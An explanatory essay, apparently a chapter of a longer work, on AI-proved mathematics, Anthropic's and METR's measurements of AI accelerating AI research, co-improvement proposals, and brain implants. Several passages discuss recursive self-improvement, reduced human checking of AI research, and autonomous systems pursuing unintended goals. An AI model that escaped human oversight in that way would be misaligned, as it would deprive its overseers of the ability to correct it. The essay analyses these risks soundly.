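William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal for his work in geometry, gave the classic account of what mathematicians are for in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He wrote that what mathematicians accomplish is "to advance human understanding of mathematics" (quoted in Boston Review). He thought that a proof is valuable mainly because it helps people think, and that it was a mistake to begin by asking how mathematicians prove theorems.

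One of Thurston's examples was the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer check a large number of cases. Thurston thought the controversy that followed came from people wanting to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubt that it was.

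He also described his early work on foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. He proved one theorem after another, in papers that outsiders found hard to follow, and other mathematicians began to leave the field because they thought he was answering all its questions. Thurston believed that plenty of interesting ones remained. In his later work he put more effort into sharing his ways of thinking, so that others could join in. OpenAI's October release resembles his early papers, on a much larger scale.

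Many mathematicians took Thurston's side in 2026. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematical work and says its real product is human understanding. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about asking "why?" and that Alpöge's proof "doesn't answer it at all". Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that one doesn't fully understand.

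The contrary view is that a true result is useful whether or not anyone understands its proof. Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers is an example. If the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet *L*-functions, any number *n* that passes a quick calculation for every base up to 2(ln *n*)² is certainly prime. A 100-digit number requires about 106,000 calculations. Now that Claude and Alpöge have proved this version of the hypothesis, a programmer can rely on the test without understanding the proof. The practical gain is small, since other proven tests exist, but many papers also assume the Riemann hypothesis, and their conclusions no longer depend on an unproved assumption. People also want answers out of curiosity. Discussing the object that the 1996 paper had ruled out, a mathematician named Engel told Quanta Magazine that without AI "maybe we all would have died not knowing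 the answer".

People can use a theorem without understanding its proof, but a mathematician who wants to apply the proof's ideas to another problem needs to understand it. If AI systems can reuse those ideas by themselves, human understanding may stop contributing to new results, as it did in chess. It could still be worth having for its own sake.

AI may help people to understand more, too. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) says that he has used it to better understand ideas that interest him. Aaronson describes a faster pace, with old questions getting "straight-up answered, rather than slowly illuminated with a drip-drip-drip of clues". He says that a new theorem about what computers can verify by exchanging two quantum messages, proved with the help of AI, would have been one of the top results in its field in 2025, but now he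 has to remind himself that it happened. He compares the week to the start of a singularity, the point at which AI progress outpaces people, and hopes it will stay confined to hard mathematics.

On Thurston's view, people can't become obsolete in mathematics because nobody else can do their understanding for them, but that doesn't mean anyone will pay them to do it. The anonymous mathematician has a family to feed and needs tenure, a permanent post that normally depends on published research. They find the reply that mathematics is about understanding true but unhelpful. In a month, they had solved enough open problems with GPT Pro to release ten papers in a semester, but they thought releasing that many would be "clearly wrong". Since AI can write both proofs and explanations, they see no way for a journal to tell whether an author understands anything. They would abolish journals and have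 mathematicians explain AI proofs to one another in person, with jobs going to those who teach and collaborate well.

Mathematicians could begin such a change, since they largely decide what counts as good work in their field. In October, 32 of them met at Harvard and made recommendations on reviewing and hiring, some of which departments could adopt immediately. But departments still need universities and governments to fund the posts, and these funders may be satisfied if machines supply the theorems.

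## AI research at Anthropic: what the researchers still do

No program can check whether AI research is correct the way a small program can check a proof that an AI system writes in Lean, because much of the research consists of deciding which experiments are worth running and how far to believe their results. The research also produces better models, which will do more of the next round of research. Anthropic is the best-documented example, although it supplied most of the documents itself.

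### Who does each step

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn more if its training text included more textbooks. She first has to decide whether the question deserves time and computing power. Someone then designs an experiment, perhaps training two small models on different mixtures of text, and someone writes and runs the code. Someone has to judge whether the difference between the two models is real, and whether it would still appear in a model a thousand times larger. Finally, the people in charge of the next model decide whether to change its training text, and a wrong decision may spoil a very expensive training run.

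By June 2026, Claude was doing much of the work in the middle of this sequence. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method, and that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. Claude was much weaker at choosing goals.

| Step | Who did it at Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Mostly people |
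| Designing the experiment | People and Claude, which can often work out the method once it has a goal |
| Writing the code and running it | Mostly Claude |
| Judging the results | People, with Claude's help |
| Deciding what goes into the next model | People |

Claude took over the coding quickly. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the 132 Anthropic engineers surveyed in August 2025 could completely hand over at most 20% of their tasks, mainly tedious ones. By May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's hardest and vaguest coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Tom's Hardware, which reports these figures, notes that nobody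 outside the company had audited them and that Anthropic had just filed to sell shares to the public.

The speed test is the chess-like kind of research because a clock measures the improvement. Researchers have no similar measure for deciding whether textbooks are a more promising subject than, say, the order in which a model sees its training text.

### The R&D Automation Index

In September Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". Here, "leads" means that Claude does the work under human supervision, a level of automation that Anthropic labels AL4. By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August.

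Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. The ratings might favor Claude, or reflect a confidently worded work log rather than real leadership. A consistent bias would probably not turn a flat trend into such a steep one, but it could easily make the 26% too high or too low.

Claude's share of the work can also rise without people doing any less. If a company with 100 research projects, all led by people, adds 35 led by Claude, then Claude leads 26% of the projects, but people lead as many as before. If nobody would previously have bothered with those 35, the human contribution to the important projects hasn't changed. Claude's share would also be 26% if it had taken over 26 of the original 100 projects, but people would then lead only 74.

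Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes his estimate. But companies presumably automate the easiest work first, so the remaining three-quarters of the work may take longer to automate than the first quarter did.

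### What METR found

The most thorough outside examination of this work is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 key employees. According to a list quoted by Zvi, the data covered test scores for unreleased models, training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, counts of code, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR had no access to the unreleased models and did not ask to try them. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

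METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmark results into one score. The acceleration is the slope of the scores after October 2025 divided by the slope before it. METR estimated this ratio at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a commentary on the LessWrong forum, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, so the earlier trend must have been about 15 points a year, or about half the recent rate.

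That interval understates the uncertainty because it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. METR could get anything from 1.1 to 2.9 by changing an assumption about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included all developers, the figure was 1.4. This would fit one of METR's cautions, reported by Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A company recovering from a slow period can appear to accelerate more than the field as a whole.

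The evidence for a sustained acceleration depends heavily on three unreleased models, called Models 2, 3 and 4 in the report. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The public models' scores alone could reflect a single jump when Mythos Preview appeared, followed by growth at the old rate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Anthropic might have caused that jump by using more computing power than its trend implied, in which case later models would fall back to a slower pace. The unreleased models make that less likely because they kept improving quickly, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But dprkay found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well.

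METR also considered evidence beyond the index. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Some colleagues disagreed, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports. Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they were at least not confirming what they already believed.

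It is harder to say how much of this came from AI. METR attributes about 80% of the October acceleration to AI, a subjective estimate, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for 0.72 of the additional 0.9, and without the other causes the pace would be about 1.7 times the old one. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One person told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more of them.

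In this second account, people choose ideas and Claude tests them, which is close to Licklider's partnership. METR also heard that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, though there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. It found no case so far in which AI, entirely by itself, made a highly significant contribution to the most important stages of training. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agrees with many of METR's conclusions and repeats this one in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

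METR saw no shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

Outsiders can't check most of these judgements. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material, but it could not publish the material. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. That is a respectable reason, and the redactions may even be right if the aim is to slow the race. But a company with something embarrassing to hide could give the same reason, and readers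 of the public version can only tell the difference by trusting METR.

### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive at their own work, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Despite these estimates, the company as a whole moves only twice as fast.

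One answer comes from Amdahl's law for steps that follow one another. If AI makes a share *p* of the work 12 times as fast, the overall speed-up is

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/12).

For *S* = 2, *p* must be about 55%. In a project that used to take 100 days, 55 days of work now take under 5, and AI hasn't shortened the other 45, so the project takes about 50 days. Those 45 days might include meetings, hard thinking and waiting for a training run. The two figures are consistent if employees were thinking mainly of the 55 days when they voted.

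The calculation shows that the figures are compatible, but it doesn't prove that AI speeds up 55% of the work. I chose 55% to make the answer 2, and METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 would require anything from 25% to 73%. The formula also leaves out work done in parallel, and a model's score can rise because the company trains it with more computing power, even if researchers don't finish anything sooner.

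The figure of 12 is weaker still. Employees voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. People may remember Claude writing a week's code in an afternoon but forget the time they spent finding its mistake. In its May 2026 review, METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, wording and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing reply as negative.

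The meaning of "12 times as productive" is unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strictly defines an earlier claim of fourfold productivity: Anthropic would be equally happy to have no AI if its technical staff could instead do four hours of every activity, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. According to the essay, it is very unlikely that the company's AI was worth that much. Someone who writes 12 times as many lines of code may sincerely vote for 12 without meaning productivity in this strict sense.

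Counts of code have the same problem. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that researchers' total output must still have more than doubled if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. One comment on Kwa's post describes a team that can now test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. If that is typical, much of the extra code goes into ideas that people would once have rejected without coding them.

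Randomised trials avoid some of these problems but are getting harder to run. METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% in early 2025. When it tried again with newer tools, many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). Those who expect the most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would underestimate AI's benefit.

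In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud avoided this problem by giving everyone AI. They randomly assigned people to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. This is better evidence than a poll, but it comes from a pilot on one task with a clear score. We also can't compare the 1.8 with the 12, because it is the gain from a newer model over an older one and nobody did the task without AI.

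### Why twice as fast might require ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, reconciles the figures differently. She argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast.

Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. Suppose each used to supply one unit of progress a year. To reach four units while compute still supplies one, algorithms have to supply three, so algorithmic progress must triple. But researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes for simplicity that labour *L* and experiment compute *C* matter equally, so that

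algorithmic progress ∝ √(*L* × *C*).

If *C* stays the same, tripling the result takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for algorithmic progress of two to three times the old rate, which means four to nine times the labour. She then raises her estimate to about ten times, because researchers who move faster use up the easy discoveries sooner. She describes this as ten days of work for every day that passes outside, and notes that it is surprisingly close to the employees' figure of 12.

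The agreement depends heavily on the square root, so it is less impressive than it looks. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling algorithmic progress would take about 4.8 times the labour, and at 0.3 it would take 39 times. Cotra also says her estimate is very uncertain.

The two explanations fit today's figures about equally well but lead to very different expectations. The table applies the serial formula to 55% of the work, and Cotra's square root to all of it, with algorithms and compute contributing equally at the start. It doesn't account for new ideas becoming harder to find.

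| How much AI speeds up the work it helps with | Overall pace, serial steps | Overall pace, square root |
|---|---|---|
| 6× | 1.8× | 1.7× |
| 12× | 2.0× | 2.2× |
| 100× | 2.2× | 5.5× |
| Without limit | 2.2× | No limit |

If the serial picture is right, the 45% of work that AI doesn't help with already limits the company's pace, and a better coding assistant will barely help. Progress would then depend on whether AI can take over some of that 45%, which would include much of what researchers still do. If Cotra is right, extra labour can partly make up for scarce compute, so the pace will keep rising even if no more tasks are automated. We can't tell which picture is closer to the truth from two uncertain numbers, the 12 and the 2.

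### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, defines a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's summary, the company crosses it when overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the speedup plausibly comes from AI doing AI research rather than from more compute or other inputs.

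The company's statements moved towards this threshold over three months:

- In August, its public Risk Report acknowledged that AI had made research significantly faster but did not yet put the gain at a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident of this, because its tests were too easy to register further improvement.
- In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document published with the model, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi. The card for Haiku 5.5 later gave 1.7.
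- In the first week of November, Anthropic's share prospectus warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Then METR reported 1.9, and Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it.

These statements can all be true. "At least 1.5" is a lower bound, so it doesn't exclude 2. The Haiku card's 1.7 and METR's 1.9 come from the same kind of calculation, but METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. "May imminently meet" is compatible with a measured pace of about double, because the policy's baseline is the *fastest* sustained earlier rate, while METR's is an average over 19 months. If Anthropic once sustained 17 points a year, for example, a pace of 29 is only 1.7 times as fast. A company could also double its pace with AI accounting for only part of the increase, so people could still dispute whether it meets the second condition.

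But "less than two" can be true and still mislead. METR also read the private version of the August report, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. Brinsa reports that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and that METR thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought the public version understated the acceleration overall. But in the private report, Anthropic also judged its estimate more likely to be too high than too low.

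METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If so, the warning reached the public nearly four months late. Because the threshold depends on a ratio between two uncertain slopes, such delays will always be possible. Anthropic also decides when the evidence is good enough to conclude that the threshold has been crossed, and would then have to act on that conclusion.

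### Will the acceleration feed itself?

Cotra thinks that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Suppose each doubling of AI ability makes research *a* times as productive but the next doubling *b* times as hard. Each doubling then takes *b*/*a* times as long as the one before, so the acceleration compounds only if *a* is greater than *b*.

If *b*/*a* is 0.8 and the current doubling takes six months, the next takes 4.8 months and the one after that 3.8. However many doublings there are, their times never add up to more than 6/(1 − 0.8) = 30 months. Something would stop the process before then, but a great deal could happen first. If *b*/*a* is 1.1, the next doublings take 6.6 and 7.3 months, so progress slows even though AI keeps making researchers more productive. A one-off doubling of the pace, which is roughly what METR measured, is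 possible in either case.

In July, METR published a summary of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* in which Whitfill and Cunningham addressed this question. In September, Cunningham and colleagues argued that the feedback loops were weak. METR's later findings are some evidence against that view, since METR saw neither strongly diminishing returns nor a serious bottleneck. They don't refute it, because METR was unsure about the bottlenecks and a year of fast progress is a short time in which to see returns diminish.

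Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is more sceptical about the benchmarks themselves. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in real work. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than popular forecasts implied. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark, while real research is messier. METR accepts a version of this criticism, since the AECI also concentrates on tasks with checkable answers. But Naam uses little data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't released comparable figures, so he can't show that METR was wrong about Anthropic.

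In a small experiment reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers also tried GPT-5.6 Sol, a rival model, on one of the papers, and it did no better.

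People had already chosen these questions, so poor taste in problems can't fully explain the agents' weakness. The agents could run experiments but couldn't turn them into research that an expert would accept. The sample was only two papers, and the original authors may have preferred work that resembled their own. Kirgis and colleagues also published in July, before Anthropic had finished Models 3 and 4. Still, benchmark scores are least informative about this kind of work, and the result agrees with METR's finding that AI had made no major contribution to training by itself.

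OpenAI's experience is similar. On 6 September the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Such a system can still be very useful to a laboratory, but someone has to notice when it needs help.

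### Who decides how much people check

OpenAI intends to have a full automated AI researcher, rather than an intern-level one, by March 2028. The journalist Kelsey Piper argues that the companies therefore plan to shrink the human role in checking the work. This seems a fair description of their research targets, since a company can't pursue full automation of research and also expect people to read most of it. It is less fair as a description of everything they want. Amodei, for example, has asked for laws against full recursive self-improvement, which would restrict Anthropic too.

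The researchers who still choose questions and judge results have a real role, but much of it will last only while they do these things better than Claude. Their managers can change how much checking they do without asking anyone outside the company. METR's investigators understood the pace of the research better than almost anyone else outside Anthropic and kept control of their conclusions, but they needed the company's permission to show the evidence. Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Zvi wants Congress to demand METR's full report. Even though members of Congress couldn't improve Anthropic's experiments, they could compel the company to produce the pages it removed.

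## Proposals to keep people useful: joint research and brain implants

Some researchers want to keep people useful by building AI systems that work well with them. Others want to connect brains to computers so that people can keep up with AI.

### Co-improvement

In December 2025, two researchers at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, proposed building AI that does AI research with people, so that both improve. Weston and Foerster (2025) call this *co-improvement* in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They argue that the field should pursue it instead of self-improving AI, which they describe as an attempt to remove people from research as quickly as possible.

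Weston and Foerster object to only some of what researchers call self-improvement. In a loose sense, any model that adjusts its own internal numbers during training improves itself, and some models already write their own training data and grade their own answers. Efforts to have models redesign their own structure and rewrite their own code are at an early stage. Recursive self-improvement would combine all of these, and Weston and Foerster call it a "theoretical vision". They think giving AI this much autonomy without guidance is dangerous, because people could misuse it or it could pursue goals its makers did not intend.

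Under co-improvement, people and AI would share every stage of research. They would look for failures in current models, agree on a problem and build a benchmark to measure it. Then they would think of methods, run experiments and analyse the errors, which would suggest the next problem. They would also develop safety methods and the values that models should follow. People should learn from the work.

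Researchers already work with AI every day, but Weston and Foerster argue that today's models learned to collaborate mostly as a by-product of other training. Models became good at coding because companies put a lot of effort into it, and Weston and Foerster think the same should work for collaboration. They call for benchmarks that measure how well an AI works with researchers, and for training data and methods that raise the scores. Their goal is better research, which they contrast with designing systems to produce whole papers automatically.

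They claim that co-improvement would be faster because people and AI currently have different strengths. Many of the field's big advances combined new data with a new method. For example, AlexNet, a neural network, learned from ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. Researchers tried many approaches that failed before finding each combination, and a good AI colleague should help them find the next one sooner.

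They claim joint research would also be safer, because people who take part in every step have more chances to steer it. A fully autonomous system with the goal of "solving AI" might pursue a version of that goal that ignores human needs. They also suggest that people could work with an AI that is superhuman at machine learning theory to build provably safe systems.

### When people and AI no longer have different strengths

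The speed claim depends on people and AI having complementary strengths, which Weston and Foerster accept may not last. In the long run, they expect AI to surpass people "in all task metrics, and by a large margin". They also expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself, which would no longer need its human partners.

Yet they also envision people as "always a necessary, but maximally augmented, part" of all types of decisions. It is hard to see what people would be necessary for. An AI that is better than people at every task might still make a few mistakes that a person would catch, and if computing power were scarce, it might make sense to leave some work to people. But the more AI surpasses people, the fewer such mistakes it makes, and a person who needs a week to find one delays everything that depends on the answer. These arguments might justify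 keeping people involved for a long time, but not forever.

People could still be necessary if a law required their approval. A panel of people, like the hotel owner, could have authority over each new AI design without improving it. But if parliament repealed the law, a company could skip the panel without making its product worse. Weston and Foerster ask the AI community to "fully embrace" their vision, but they don't explain who would make or enforce such rules.

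I think their best reply is to give up the claim that people will always be useful and argue instead that joint research prepares people to use authority well. Researchers who have worked on each generation of AI will understand the next one better than people who receive a finished system. An AI that has learned to work with colleagues should also be easier to question. And people would have made the most important choices about its values while they could still follow the arguments. This would help with the tracing condition, which requires somebody to understand the system they answer for.

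But companies already have a reason to keep people involved while joint research is the fastest method. Once AI can do research faster on its own, safety is the only reason left to keep them, and companies can profit by removing them.

### Two responses from people who build AI

In *Import AI 437*, an issue of his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calls co-improvement a sensible goal that may be hard to achieve. He compares its supporters to a security guard in the television series *The Wire* who tries to enforce the law on a rising gangster. The gangster tells the guard that he wants the world to be one way, but it is the other. Clark thinks the researchers may be anxious about automated research and "grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist".

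This is a guess about motives and doesn't show that joint research would be slower or less safe. But it raises a fair doubt about what AI companies, including Anthropic, will choose to do.

Jeff Clune disagrees with Weston and Foerster more directly. He and Foerster helped create *The AI Scientist*, one of the automatic research systems that the co-improvement paper contrasts with its own approach. Clune has since co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that works on self-improving AI. He writes in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that he has lost sleep over the dangers, and he gives three reasons for going ahead.

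- Superintelligence could cure diseases, end poverty and protect the environment, and he thinks these benefits outweigh the risks.
- People will build self-improving AI anyway, so those who care about safety should help to build it.
- The same methods can make AI safer. He and others at the company have developed programs that automatically search AI models for weaknesses, which people can then repair.

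The first reason supports building superintelligence but doesn't show that people should leave the research. Weston and Foerster hope for similar benefits. Parents of a sick child have a strong reason to want a cure soon, so the disagreement depends on whether autonomous research would find one much sooner and how much risk it would add. Clune doesn't estimate either in the essay.

The second reason is weaker than it looks, because even if self-improving AI is inevitable, another company in the race may make it arrive sooner. Clune's company makes the outcome safer only if its safety work outweighs this effect. He also has a financial interest in the answer, although he held these views long before he founded the company. The third reason seems right to me, but it applies equally well to co-improvement. A program can search for weaknesses by itself while people decide which ones matter and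 whether to release the model.

### Tests of joint research in 2026

Weston's team at Meta tested part of the proposal in October 2026. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent running Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to create benchmarks for other research agents. A useful benchmark has to be difficult, since one that every model passes can't show which is better. The agent had ten rounds to improve a set of ten tasks. Other AI systems attempted the tasks, and an AI judge rejected faulty or impossible versions.

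In some runs, people gave the agent one sentence about what to measure. In others, they wrote a detailed specification and chose the source material. In one of the resulting benchmarks, Rebuttal Bench, an AI must judge whether a scientist's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism. Another, Graveyard Bench, tests whether an AI avoids proposing ideas that have already failed. The table gives the scores of Claude Opus 5, which took no part in building the benchmarks. A lower score means a harder one.

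| Human direction | Rebuttal Bench | Graveyard Bench |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 83.1 | 90.7 |
| Detailed specification and chosen sources | 65.9 | 84.4 |

Without human direction, the agent chose its own subject and produced a benchmark on which Opus 5 scored 98.0. That figure comes from a single run, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the subject or to luck. People also supplied source material in the detailed runs, which may have helped as much as their advice did.

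A third benchmark gives a fairer comparison. Agents must repair training code with faults that lower a model's performance without causing an error message. After five rounds, the tasks were still too easy. Li and colleagues then made two copies of the run and gave one three further instructions, such as setting jobs that take several hours. Muse Spark scored 64.2 on the best version of the benchmark from the copy with the extra instructions and 88.1 on the best from the other. Both copies started from the same point, so the instructions probably made much of the difference, though each was again only one run.

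The researchers conclude that human direction helps current agents when it is concrete, and they expect this to change as models improve. They think the hardest thing to delegate is deciding which problems are worth making difficult. But their experiments scored benchmarks on difficulty and validity, so the results can't show that people chose more important problems than the agent did.

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares different amounts of human involvement in a system that takes a research idea through to a finished paper, testing each arrangement on ten topics. The system produced seven acceptable papers when people advised it at six important points, five when they had to approve every one of its 23 stages, and two when they gave no advice.

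One topic, comparing ways of testing a statistical model on small samples, shows how the advice could help. Working alone, the system reported zero error for all eight methods. These were real measurements, so they passed its automatic check for invented figures, but the results could not be used to identify the best method. In the other version, the advice included checking that the methods gave different results, and the experiment produced a usable comparison.

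Liu and colleagues conclude that well-timed advice beats both full autonomy and constant supervision. I'm less sure that it beats constant supervision, which included the same advice at the same six points and added mostly plain approvals elsewhere. The researchers suggest that these approvals added noise, but it is odd that approvals would spoil so many papers, and with only ten topics, chance could explain much of the gap. On a larger test of 25 topics, which covered only the experiments, the version with advice scored 0.648 out of 1 and the autonomous version scored 0.596. The advice was also scripted in advance, so the study measures how much good advice helps but doesn't show that a busy researcher would give it.

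Neither study measured people working without AI, so neither can show whether the pair beat both partners. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for programming. Its 45 participants solved 18.89% of the tasks alone and 31.11% with AI, while AI alone solved 0.67%. The researchers built this complementarity into the test by keeping a type of task only if a standard model solved at most 5% of its examples and other leading models at most 10%. The study therefore shows that such tasks existed in 2025, but not how common they are in ordinary work, and newer models may solve many of them.

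Joint work therefore beat autonomous agents in all three comparisons. The evidence supports Weston and Foerster's view of the present, but it doesn't show how long the advantage will last.

*Atria Dawn* (2026) describes a similar partnership in a real project, based on 769 records of tasks that 56 people carried out while developing an AI model of that name. In decisions about methods, the most common pattern was for AI to propose an option and a person to select it. People made the final choice in 85.5% of these decisions and in 93.4% of those about goals. When a task ran into serious difficulty, human help enabled it to continue 76% of the time, usually by supplying missing information or a diagnosis. People almost never took over the work.

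The participants reported these choices themselves, and nobody tested whether the AI would have chosen worse. Over four weeks, the typical number of agent actions per human instruction rose from 11.0 to 28.5. The developers warn that people could become reviewers who can only say "yes". Many of them had already switched off the agents' requests for permission because the requests slowed down long runs.

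The collaboration benchmarks that Weston and Foerster wanted have begun to appear. *PersonaScienceBench* (2026) gives an agent a fixed scientific task and varies the simulated researcher it has to consult. Some of these researchers explain readily, while others answer only the literal question or misremember a detail. The agent can find out what they want only by talking to them. Ordinary benchmarks don't test this skill because they supply complete instructions.

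Li and colleagues also trained models to collaborate, using simulated users who reveal or change their requirements during a conversation. On programming problems with these users, a small model's success rate rose from 23.0% to 43.2%, and a larger one's from 37.2% to 50.6%. So companies can train this skill, as Weston and Foerster predicted. But the training may also make an AI better at working without people, since the small model's success rate on problems with complete instructions rose from 36.8% to 42.8%. The larger model did not improve on those problems.

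### The argument for merging with AI

While Weston and Foerster would change the AI to suit people, Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, wants to change people. At the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2017, he said that computers could communicate at a trillion bits a second, while a person typing on a phone managed about ten. A *bit* is the information in one answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. He thought a fast connection to the brain might solve both "the control problem and the usefulness problem".

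Musk explained the idea further in Tim Urban's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017). He argued that people with phones are already partly machine, since the phone stores information and calculates for them. In his view, the slow connection between them limits people, especially when they send information to the machine. If that connection were fast enough, AI would feel like a part of the person, and people would not fall behind it.

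Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a different argument in *The Merge* (2017). He argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to dominate the planet and only one can. He concluded that a merge was "probably our best-case scenario", because people and AI would then be on one team. His definition of merging was broad enough to include electrodes in the brain and a close friendship with a chatbot.

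Altman's conclusion that a merge would prevent conflict holds only if the AI's goals already match the person's or the person can control them. A connection alone isn't enough, since two countries can have excellent telephone lines and still go to war. A company that ran the AI could also gain influence over what its customers think.

### How fast brain implants are

Today's implants help people who can't speak or move. Electrodes record the activity of brain cells while a person tries to speak or to move their fingers, and software learns which patterns go with which sounds or movements. To compare these systems with ordinary communication, we can assume five characters to a word and about one bit of information per character, since English text is quite predictable. A person who produces *w* words a minute then communicates

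*R* = 5*w*/60 = *w*/12

bits a second.

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant, attempted typing (2026) | 22 | 1.8 |
| Implant, attempted speech turned into a voice (2025) | 47.5 | 4.0 |
| Implant, attempted speech turned into text at home (2025) | 56 | 4.7 |
| Fast typing by hand | 120 | 10 |
| Ordinary speech | 160 | 13 |

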